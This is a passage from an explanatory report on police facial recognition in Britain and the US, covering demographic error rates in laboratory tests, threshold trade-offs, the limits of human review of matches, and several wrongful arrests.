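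Small trials provide little evidence about either kind of error. A government trial at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, scanned about 10,000 faces with no false alerts (*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, 2026). At London's rate, the expected number of false alerts was 0.03. Even a system with ten times that rate would have had roughly a 70% chance of producing none.

To measure how often a live system misses people on a watchlist, police have to know who walked past the cameras. The College of Policing describes the only way to do this. Police put volunteers, usually officers or staff, on a separate test list called a Blue Watchlist, have them walk past the cameras, and divide the number of correct alerts by the number of passes. British Transport Police does this at the start of deployments, but the results it promises to publish include the false alert rate and not the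 share of volunteers the system detected.

Even a perfect score in a test with volunteers would be weak evidence that the system reliably finds people on the watchlist. If it recognises the volunteers on all 20 of 20 passes, it could still be missing up to about 14% of people like them, at the usual 95% confidence level. Police staff who volunteer may also be easier to recognise than people on the real watchlist, whose custody photographs can be years old and who may look down or cover their faces when they see the van.

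## Differences in error rates by race, sex and age

A live camera applies the same threshold to everyone, but the risk of a false alert differs between groups because it depends on how similarity scores are distributed within each group. In a hypothetical example, pairs of different people score 0.20 on average in one group and 0.25 in another, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.60, about 32 pairs per million would falsely match in the first group and 233 in the second, a sevenfold difference. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would cut these rates to about 3 and 32 per million, but the ratio between them would grow to about nine.

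Training data can cause such a gap. A network learns to separate the kinds of faces that are common in its training pictures, so it may give similar templates to two people from a group that was rare in them. NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects supports this explanation. Most algorithms produced more false positives for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several algorithms developed in China did not produce more for East Asian faces. NIST also found more false positives for women than for men, though a few of the best search algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups.

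Exposure also affects accuracy, because a camera adjusted for a bright street may record a dark-skinned face with little contrast, which leaves less detail for the template. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a document for Essex Police, lists shadows, ambient light and the depth of skin pigmentation among the factors that can affect a match.

Who is on the watchlist also affects the risk of a false alert, because most of a person's lookalikes come from their own demographic group. A Black woman's risk is roughly the number of listed people in each group multiplied by her chance of falsely matching any given one of them, summed over all groups. Adding Black women to the list therefore raises her risk even if the software stays the same.

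### The algorithm used live in London and South Wales

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC algorithm that both forces use. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports that 405 people aged 12 to 76 walked past police cameras at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were police cadets. The researchers had about 4,000 passes to analyse.

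The researchers later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. This list was far longer than any police force had used, but a normal one would have produced too few errors to compare the groups. To measure misses, the researchers added photographs of the volunteers, which were at most a day or two old. Nobody checked the matches by eye, so the results reflect only the software's performance.

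| Threshold | Listed people found | False positive identification rate | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the passes by the camera but were two thirds of the people falsely matched at a match threshold of 0.56. An imbalance this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred tests.

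Misses varied less. With looser rules on which face images to accept, the software found 89% of listed people at a threshold of 0.60. The rate was 91% for Asian, 89% for White and 86% for Black volunteers. It was lowest for Black women, at 83%, but the difference was just short of statistically significant at the 5% level. The software found 84% of those under 21 and 93% of those over 42. Part of this age gap came from crowding. Most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day, when the software found 91% of people taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter people, probably because other pedestrians hid them.

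Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.60 and above because the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equity because only seven people were falsely matched at 0.60 with the looser rules. All seven were Black or Asian, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If race made no difference, that would happen about 1.5% of the time. This figure is only suggestive, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the result.

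The test produced no false alerts at 0.64, the threshold London now uses, but it was too small to show whether the rare errors at that threshold are spread evenly across demographic groups. Checking 4,000 passes against 178,000 photographs makes about 712 million comparisons. London's cameras produced roughly one false alert per five billion comparisons in 2026, and at that rate the test would have produced 0.14 false alerts on average.

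Mansfield also estimated how the choice of watchlist affects false alert rates. With a watchlist of 10,000 people with the same demographic mix as London's arrests and a threshold of 0.56, the rate was 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. With the same software and threshold, but a watchlist of 1,000 people matching the mix of arrests in South Wales, White men had the highest rate, 1 in 32,000, and the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000.

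### The algorithm used on the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) covers the Cognitec version used for retrospective searches. The test used good still photographs of 401 volunteers from 2022 and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

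Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The false positive rates measure how often it returned a match when the person was not in the database. Cognitec's scores use a different scale from NEC's.

| Threshold | True positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
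| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, nearly 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. For White people it was 0.04%, which probably reflects a single wrong match, so the finding that the rate for Black people was more than 100 times as high is imprecise. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

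The official *Summary* (2025) says that the police's setting returned the true match in over 99% of searches where it was in the database. A detective rarely knows whether it is. The *Summary* also says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. Neither document states the setting, but the test results suggest that it was about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women would be about 10% or more.

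A false match can make a suspect of someone in the database who only looks like the person police are searching for. The race and sex of those wrongly matched depend partly on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the make-up of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people searched for had the same mix of race and sex as the people arrested. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests but 27% of these false matches. Black women made up 1% of arrests and 9% of the false matches, and White men 69% and 29%. The test database held equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so the exact shares will differ in practice.

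The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only about a week before it responded with its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Why Essex Police stopped scanning

Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which it had last deployed on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit. The force uses a Corsight algorithm, but its earlier equality assessment had relied on tests of other forces' software. The supplier claimed to have one of the least biased algorithms available, but NIST held no information to support the figures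 it cited.

Essex Police had commissioned two tests of its live facial recognition system, and paused its use of the system after receiving the first, by the University of Cambridge (Essex Police, *Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). In this test, 188 actors walked past police vans during real deployments in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At the force's threshold of 55 out of 100, the system found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*).

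The main bias was in how often the system correctly recognised people. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. A wanted Black man was therefore more likely to be caught than a wanted White man walking past the same van. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, told the journalists that this warranted further investigation.

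The Cambridge test also produced six false matches, four of them for Black participants. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the study as calling this "suggestive rather than conclusive". Black participants made up 23.8% of the observations, so if the risk were equal across groups, they would account for four or more of six false matches about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but one lookalike can cause several false matches.

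In the second test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the laboratory replayed its 2022 video through the Corsight software. At a match threshold of 55, three people caused all seven false alerts. The software found 89% of people on the watchlist at that threshold, including 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In the first test, Black men were also found more often than other men, and the difference was statistically significant.

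The gap between 51% and 89% probably comes from differences in how the tests were run. The laboratory's volunteers were told not to look down at their phones, their watchlist photographs were taken the same day, and the video came from cameras in London and Cardiff. The Cambridge figure is probably a better guide to what Essex's own cameras detect.

In the National Physical Laboratory test, at a threshold of 50, the false positive rate was 2.67% for Black women, while White people had no false positives. The laboratory scaled the Black women's rate down to 0.267% for a watchlist of 18,000 and judged the software not equitable at that setting, because the rate exceeded the College of Policing's guide figure of 0.1%. For a watchlist of 1,800, the rate fell to 0.027% and the laboratory judged the software equitable, although the ratio between the groups had not changed.

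Essex Police says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge team's view that its finding of four in six was unlikely to be due to chance alone. The second test supports the force's claim only at 55 and above, where there were too few errors to compare.

The force resumed scanning in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. Before the pause, its cameras had produced four false alerts in 2,586,230 faces, according to Jennings. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the company counted no false alerts in 353,000 faces after scanning resumed. At the old rate, that many faces would produce about half a false alert on average, so the absence of false alerts does not show an improvement.

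Essex Police does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) tells forces to test for bias from both the watchlist and the software, and testing for watchlist bias requires those records.

### Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London

Eight of the ten people London's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police said that this was a very small sample and that any imbalances were not statistically significant, the BBC reported. Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure disturbing. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes.

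Whether eight in ten is surprising depends on the share of false alerts expected to involve Black people. The figures below use several assumptions about that share and treat each false alert as independent.

| Assumption | Expected Black share of false alerts | Chance of eight or more in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd matches London's population in the 2021 census, equal risk | 13.5% | 1 in 260,000 |
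| 30% of the crowd is Black, equal risk | 30% | 0.16% |
| 50% of the crowd is Black, equal risk | 50% | 5.5% |
| 40% of the crowd and 50% of the watchlist are Black, lookalikes only within each group | 54% | 9% |
| 30% of the crowd is Black, with four times the risk of others | 63% | 22% |

The fourth row assumes the rest of the crowd is 40% White and 20% Asian, and the rest of the watchlist is 35% White and 15% Asian. Multiplying each group's share of the crowd by its share of the list gives 0.20 for Black people, 0.14 for White people and 0.03 for Asian people. Black people would then account for 0.20 ÷ 0.37, or 54%, of false alerts, even if the algorithm treated every group alike.

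Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation unless the expected share of Black people among the false alerts was about half or more. The share could be that high if the police scanned in areas with many Black residents, used a list that included many Black people, or used software that confuses Black faces more often. The ten cases do not distinguish between these causes. They are also compatible with a true Black share anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the police are right that the sample is small.

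Big Brother Watch's figure shows who was wrongly flagged that year, but not why. If 30% of the people scanned were Black, there were about 8.5 false alerts per million Black faces scanned, compared with 0.9 per million for everyone else. Explaining the difference would require the police to publish estimates of the racial makeup of the people who passed each camera and counts by race for each watchlist.

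### What the remedies cost

A higher threshold is the quickest remedy. Raising NEC's from 0.60 to 0.64 removed all the false positives in the 2022 video, but the software missed listed people on six more of every 100 passes. Raising Corsight's from 55 to 63 also removed all the false positives and increased misses by about the same amount.

In the National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec's algorithm, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false positives, which had been unequal across groups, but increased misses unevenly. The share of Black men found fell from 98.9% to 83.0%, while the share of Asian men found fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%.

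Police have resisted this trade-off. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In Essex, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser advised against raising the threshold above 55 because the system might miss dangerous offenders. He also saw little reason to lower it to 51, which would raise the share of listed people found by 1.7 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.23 points. Big Brother Watch (2023) objected to relying on settings chosen by police to control bias, citing repeated findings of institutional racism.

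A better algorithm can reduce both false matches and missed matches. The Home Office has bought one that, according to the *Summary*, police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's algorithm, intended for the new national face-matching service, on the same set of volunteers. Police could have had newer software sooner. Cognitec had completely replaced its face-finding technology since the version they were using, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

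Police can get better results by improving the scene, for example by adding light or choosing a less crowded position. In the NEC test, the system found 91% of listed people when 70 or fewer people a minute walked towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. Rejecting poor images can reduce false positives, but it also discards some correct matches. At a threshold of 0.60, the stricter image rules lowered the false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.25% and cut the share of listed people found from 89% to 85%.

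Both laboratory tests of retrospective searches used photographs that volunteers or staff had taken carefully and usually retaken if they were out of focus. Detectives often have worse pictures, such as a single blurred still from a shop camera. They cannot retake it, and if they reject it they cannot search. The tests did not measure how much the gaps in error rates between groups widen or narrow with such pictures.

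## Human checking of matches, and wrongful arrests

When campaigners warn that facial recognition can pick the wrong person, police forces often reply that a human makes the final decision. Wilding reports that British forces used this argument to keep the biased settings on the Police National Database. The protection from a human check depends on how well people can spot a wrong match and whether they have any evidence besides the match.

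### From candidate list to arrest

At least two people normally handle the result of a retrospective search before an arrest. If the operator forwards a match from the candidate list, the investigating officer should look for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as where the person was at the time. The solicitor Gould (2026) points out in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that a match is only an investigative lead under the College of Policing's guidance.

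Operators can wrongly select people whom the software scored as weak matches. In South Wales, someone reported a stalker and gave police a picture of him. The software ranked a Black man 32nd on the candidate list, with a score of 37.3%, when a reasonable minimum would have been 70%. The operator still named him as a possible match. Officers arrested him, searched his home and car, and downloaded data from his devices. After he had been detained for about 13 hours, his solicitor asked to see the picture and recognised at once that it showed someone else.

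This account comes from *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by One Pump Court, the chambers of a barrister who worked on the arrested man's claim. The 37.3% figure is almost certainly a similarity score, though the chambers calls it a probability. The rank alone should have worried the operator, because in the National Physical Laboratory's test with good photographs, the right person came first in all but three of 3,513 searches. The police accepted a settlement offer in November 2025 and apologised.

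Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. The examiners made more false identifications and fewer correct ones with the longer lists. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and compares it with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested over a theft from a watch shop. The list in his case held 243 faces, and the examiner chose the ninth.

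### Why a large database contains a lookalike

Suppose pictures of two different people reach a certain high similarity score once in every million comparisons. A search of 500 faces then has a 0.05% chance of finding someone other than the suspect who scores that high, and a search of 24,000 has a 2.4% chance. A search of 19 million custody images, Wilding's figure for the Police National Database, would find about 19 such people. The real number depends mostly on how many people in the database share the suspect's sex, race and age.

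A larger database raises the best score among the strangers but does not change the culprit's own score, so the gap between them narrows. Vareto and colleagues tested databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people and found that each tenfold increase in size lowered the share of searches that ranked the right person first by about the same number of percentage points.

The risk to innocent people is greatest when police have never photographed the culprit. Then everyone on the candidate list is innocent, and a larger database makes the top candidate a more convincing match.

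### Why a line-up is not independent confirmation

American police often put the matched person's photograph in a line-up with five "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent, and ask a witness to pick out the culprit. If the witness picks the suspect, police may treat this as a second piece of evidence. But the software selected the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, and he may resemble the culprit much more than the fillers do. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, argues that this makes a mistaken choice more likely. A good memory of the culprit's face does little to prevent the mistake, because the lookalike fits that memory best.

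A hypothetical example shows how much of its value as evidence the line-up can lose. Suppose the suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the suspect's chance of guilt to 60%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, being picked raises it only to 27%.

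Argueta and colleagues tested how gallery size affects identifications from line-ups, using mugshots of adult Black men. Participants studied photographs of a "culprit" and then looked at line-ups of six pictures. One version included the culprit. The other versions replaced him with the most similar innocent man from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images, and kept the other five pictures the same. With larger galleries, participants were more likely to pick the innocent man and more confident when they did.

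The design probably made the innocent man stand out. The fillers ranked only 21st to 25th in similarity to the culprit in the gallery of 5,000, while the innocent man always ranked first in his gallery. Police could choose closer fillers, but witnesses would then pick fillers more often and might miss a guilty suspect. The participants had also learned the face from photographs, which is easier than remembering someone from a robbery. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often real witnesses make mistakes.

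Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit shows how a line-up can hide contrary evidence. The search returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then used an old driving licence picture in the line-up, although a newer one existed, and the victim chose the old picture. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description had not mentioned a pregnancy. James White, then Detroit's police chief, blamed investigative lapses, not the software, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023).

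In a settlement with Williams, Detroit later agreed not to arrest people solely on facial recognition results or on line-ups generated from them (Fortune, 2024). A new Indiana law goes further and forbids the line-up itself unless police have other evidence against the person.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Most people easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but they are much worse at deciding whether two pictures show the same stranger. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reports error rates above 10% for matching unfamiliar faces.

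In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) showed 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy as the chance that someone rates a pair showing one person as more alike than a pair showing two people, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Group | Number tested | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
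| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers, with less training | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | – | 0.96 |

Examiners could use their normal tools and had far longer than the students, so the gap between the two groups reflects working methods as well as skill. Results also varied widely within every group, so a reviewer's job title does not guarantee accuracy.

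Police operators must choose from a list of people who all resemble the suspect, which is harder than judging a single pair of faces. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked participants to compare a face with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million. Professional examiners were right about 70% of the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, and both groups scored about 20 percentage points lower than the examiners. Daily practice alone therefore seems to be a poor substitute for training, though some of the examiners' advantage may also come from natural ability.

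Better software makes the remaining errors harder for people to catch. Argueta and colleagues report a study by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists of possible matches from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, examiners were less likely to choose the right person when he was on the list, and less likely to reject everyone when he was not, because the wrong faces looked more like his.

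*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 volunteers on errors made by four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer rated nine pairs of different people that an algorithm had wrongly matched, and three pairs that showed the same person. The wrong matches came from three strictness settings, the loosest accepting one in 1,000 pairs of strangers and the strictest one in a million. Volunteers caught some errors at every setting, but fewer at the stricter ones. Their success also depended on which algorithm had made the error, even though the four were similarly accurate.

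Those volunteers had no training and judged especially difficult pairs, so trained staff might do better. But the volunteers did not see the algorithm's decisions. A police operator knows that the software has already put a face on the list, and that knowledge can influence their judgement.

A stricter threshold can still reduce total errors. If it cuts wrong matches from 100 to ten, and reviewers catch 50% of them instead of 70%, five errors get through instead of 30. The human check would then contribute less to safety than before, even though the whole system had improved.

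### How an algorithm's answer changes people's judgement

Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious algorithm. The labels were correct on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and unresolved on the rest. People did better when the label was correct and worse when it was wrong, although the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes this experiment and reports that people rely on the algorithm more when they have less time.

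An algorithm's decision can affect how alike two faces seem, as well as whether people call them "same" or "different". *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that Howard and colleagues found people judged two faces to be more alike after an algorithm had declared a match. An officer may therefore sincerely report a resemblance that the software's answer has exaggerated. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people rated pairs of faces, and the algorithm's decisions influenced them more when masks hid part of the face. Blurred CCTV may have a similar effect, because it also leaves the reviewer with less to judge.

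Reviewers can also reject a correct answer. Carragher and Hancock's *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports five experiments in which people saw the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90.5% accurate. Seeing these decisions significantly improved people's results, but the people and the system together still did worse than the system alone. Participants overruled some correct decisions and let some errors through. Adding a human reviewer can therefore reduce accuracy on the face comparison itself, even when the reviewer is trying to be careful.

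These experiments mostly used clear photographs and a same-or-different choice, and nobody's liberty depended on the answer. An officer who has to justify an arrest may take more care, but may also be under pressure to solve the case, which an experiment with volunteers does not reproduce.

### How officers respond to live alerts

The Metropolitan Police invited two University of Essex researchers, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, to watch its early trials of live facial recognition. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) is the best-known observation of live alerts. It covers six of the ten trial deployments, and the researchers could analyse 42 alerts from those six.

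Operators judged 16 of the 42 alerts not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd and checked the identities of 22. Fourteen of those 22 had been wrongly matched. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, operators caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or just over half. Fussey and Murray also wrote that officers tended to presume they should intervene after an alert. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

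The Metropolitan Police objected that the report was negative and unbalanced. It preferred to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000, but an officer cannot use that rate to judge how far to trust an alert. The force has since changed its software and threshold, so the figure of eight correct alerts in 42 is weak evidence of how accurate the system is today.

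In the year to September 2025, London's cameras wrongly flagged ten people, and officers did not stop four of them. That is consistent with the share of false alerts that officers caught in 2019, but ten cases are too few to show whether officers have become more or less sceptical. Since nearly every alert is now correct, an officer could go months without seeing a false one and has little practice in recognising it.

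An officer on the street can check a match much more easily than an operator with a candidate list, because the person is present and can answer questions or show identification. Most false alerts in London therefore delay people for a few minutes, although officers questioned the anti-knife-crime activist Shaun Thompson for more than 20. In a retrospective search, the suspect may not learn of the error until officers come to arrest him.

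### Three wrongful arrests

#### Angela Lipps, North Dakota

In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the portrait from a fake card through Clearview AI's software. The search led them to a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, and they shared the result with Fargo detectives.

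The detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for the surveillance pictures of the woman who used the card, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that they also assumed the card was the one used in their own case. A fake card can carry an innocent person's picture, so even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card, not who had taken it into the bank.

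A detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land. In her lawsuit, Lipps says that she and the woman in the video differed in build, features and tattoos, and that she had never been to North Dakota before her arrest (ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026)).

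*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) includes a police timeline that shows how long the error lasted. Fargo police sent the case to prosecutors on 2 June. Prosecutors charged Lipps on 1 July, and a judge then issued a warrant. Officers in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July. Fargo police say they did not learn she was in custody until 5 December, and a detective first interviewed her on 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. She left jail just before Christmas, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee. Part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned an unrelated probation matter.

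The detectives failed to make a basic check of which picture the software had searched for. Nobody in Fargo then established where Lipps had been, which could have made up for that mistake. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, defended the process because a prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed the case. Their reviews gave little protection, since neither could correct an assumption that the detectives had not noticed they were making.

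West Fargo's police chief said his department had supplied only a possible suspect, and that other agencies had to decide whether to bring charges (KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*). In March 2026, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes. He restricted searches to state and federal systems and required a commander's approval for each search. The city of Fargo denies Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million claim, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

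#### Alvi Choudhury, England

Thames Valley Police were searching for a man seen on CCTV and suspected of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. The software suggested Choudhury, and after officers compared the images, the force asked Hampshire police to arrest him in Southampton, about 100 miles away. He spent ten hours in custody. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* dates the arrest to 8 January 2026.

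Choudhury, who was 26 and had a beard, told Wilding and Booth that the suspect looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). He offered the arresting officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody. When Thames Valley officers came to interview him many hours later, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the footage.

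The visual comparison failed in this case. Gould, who represents Choudhury, thinks officers noticed the two men's broad racial resemblance and overlooked their differences. The custody photograph was also more than four years old, so officers could attribute differences in appearance to the passage of time. They might have learned about the work meetings if they had called Choudhury before arresting him.

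Thames Valley Police denies that the arrest was unlawful and says it was based on the officers' own visual assessment. But the officers compared the pictures only after the software had suggested Choudhury, so this does not show that their assessment was independent. The force told him that bias in the technology might have contributed to the arrest. An officer nevertheless saw no need to refer the case so that others could learn from it, because the police were already reviewing facial recognition at a strategic level.

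#### Robert Dillon, Florida

Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles from the McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach where a man had tried to lure a child. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a line-up. Police obtained a warrant and arrested him in August 2024. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

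The line-up seemed to confirm the match, but it relied on the same resemblance. Police also had evidence against the match that they did not give the court, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, and a search of number plate records had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. The ACLU represents Dillon in his lawsuit, so its account gives his side. If it is accurate, investigators made useful checks but did not act on the results.

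Dillon is white, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes, although most known American cases involve Black people. People in groups with lower false positive rates face less risk, but police can still arrest them without adequate evidence.

### Why the number of known cases is a minimum

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. Its list of states did not include Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a cheque fraud. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His case brings the American total to at least 16. The cases of Choudhury and the man in South Wales bring the British total to two,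 and Wilding spoke to two solicitors working on other claims.

Counts of wrongful arrests differ with the date and the evidence required. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented American cases by March 2026, while a list from the ACLU of Georgia contains at least 14.

All these figures are minimums, because a case becomes known only if the suspect finds out that police used facial recognition, which Choudhury learned only after he complained. The suspect also needs evidence of innocence, and usually a lawyer or journalist willing to take up the case. Someone who was at home alone on the day of a theft may have no records like those that freed Lipps. If that person pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, the match will appear to have been correct.

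The known cases show how the process fails, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. British police made more than 290,000 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, but dividing the two known wrongful arrests by that number would assume there were no others.

### When a human check catches errors

A human made the decision in every case above. That identifies who was responsible for the arrest, but does not show that the check was likely to stop a mistake. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers routinely arrested the person the software suggested without investigating first. EFF, the digital rights group that published the article, wants a ban on police use of face recognition. Bot Mutiny reports that Britain's police inspectorate, which does not call for a ban,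 also found that some investigators had made too few other enquiries before acting.

A human check works best when it adds information that the software did not have. Bank records, a work calendar and number plate data all pointed away from the suspects in these cases, and none of them depended on judging a face. Police can often look for such evidence before an arrest. If they have to act quickly because someone is in danger, they can at least look for it within hours of the arrest rather than five months later.

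A second opinion on the face is also useful if the reviewer forms it independently. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave better results than either alone. The examiner did not see the algorithm's answer. Police could come closer to this by hiding the scores and shuffling the candidate list before a trained examiner looks at it. They could also mix the examiner's choice with other similar faces before sending it to a colleague, so that the colleague does not know whom the first examiner picked.

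Reviewers are likely to repeat the software's error when they see only the same two pictures, already know the software's answer and have little time. A blurred probe image or an old custody photograph makes this worse because it gives them a reason to excuse differences. More approvals do not help if each person relies on the one before. In Fargo, a detective, a prosecutor and a judge all accepted the case against Lipps, although nobody had checked the assumption it was based on.

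Police forces could test their own reviewers by mixing searches that use probe images of volunteers, whose identities they know, into the normal workload. If they left some of those volunteers out of the database, they could measure how often reviewers still named someone in those volunteers' searches. That rate would show how often the human check fails when the culprit is not in the database, which is when an innocent person most needs it.

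## How software detects events in video

Event detection software turns footage into measurements, such as where each person is standing or how unusual a movement looks, and sends an alert when a measurement meets a condition that someone has set. It does not use a watchlist. In *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, Kayser-Bril counted at least 11 local police forces in Europe using such software in 2020, in cities including Warsaw, Mannheim and Toulouse.

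### Following objects and applying a rule

In the simplest design, an object detector draws a box around each person, bag or vehicle in every frame, and a tracker links the boxes across frames to follow each object. The operator sets rules for when the software should send an alert. On a railway platform, it might send one when the centre of a person's box crosses the yellow line, or when someone stays in the same small area for more than ten minutes.

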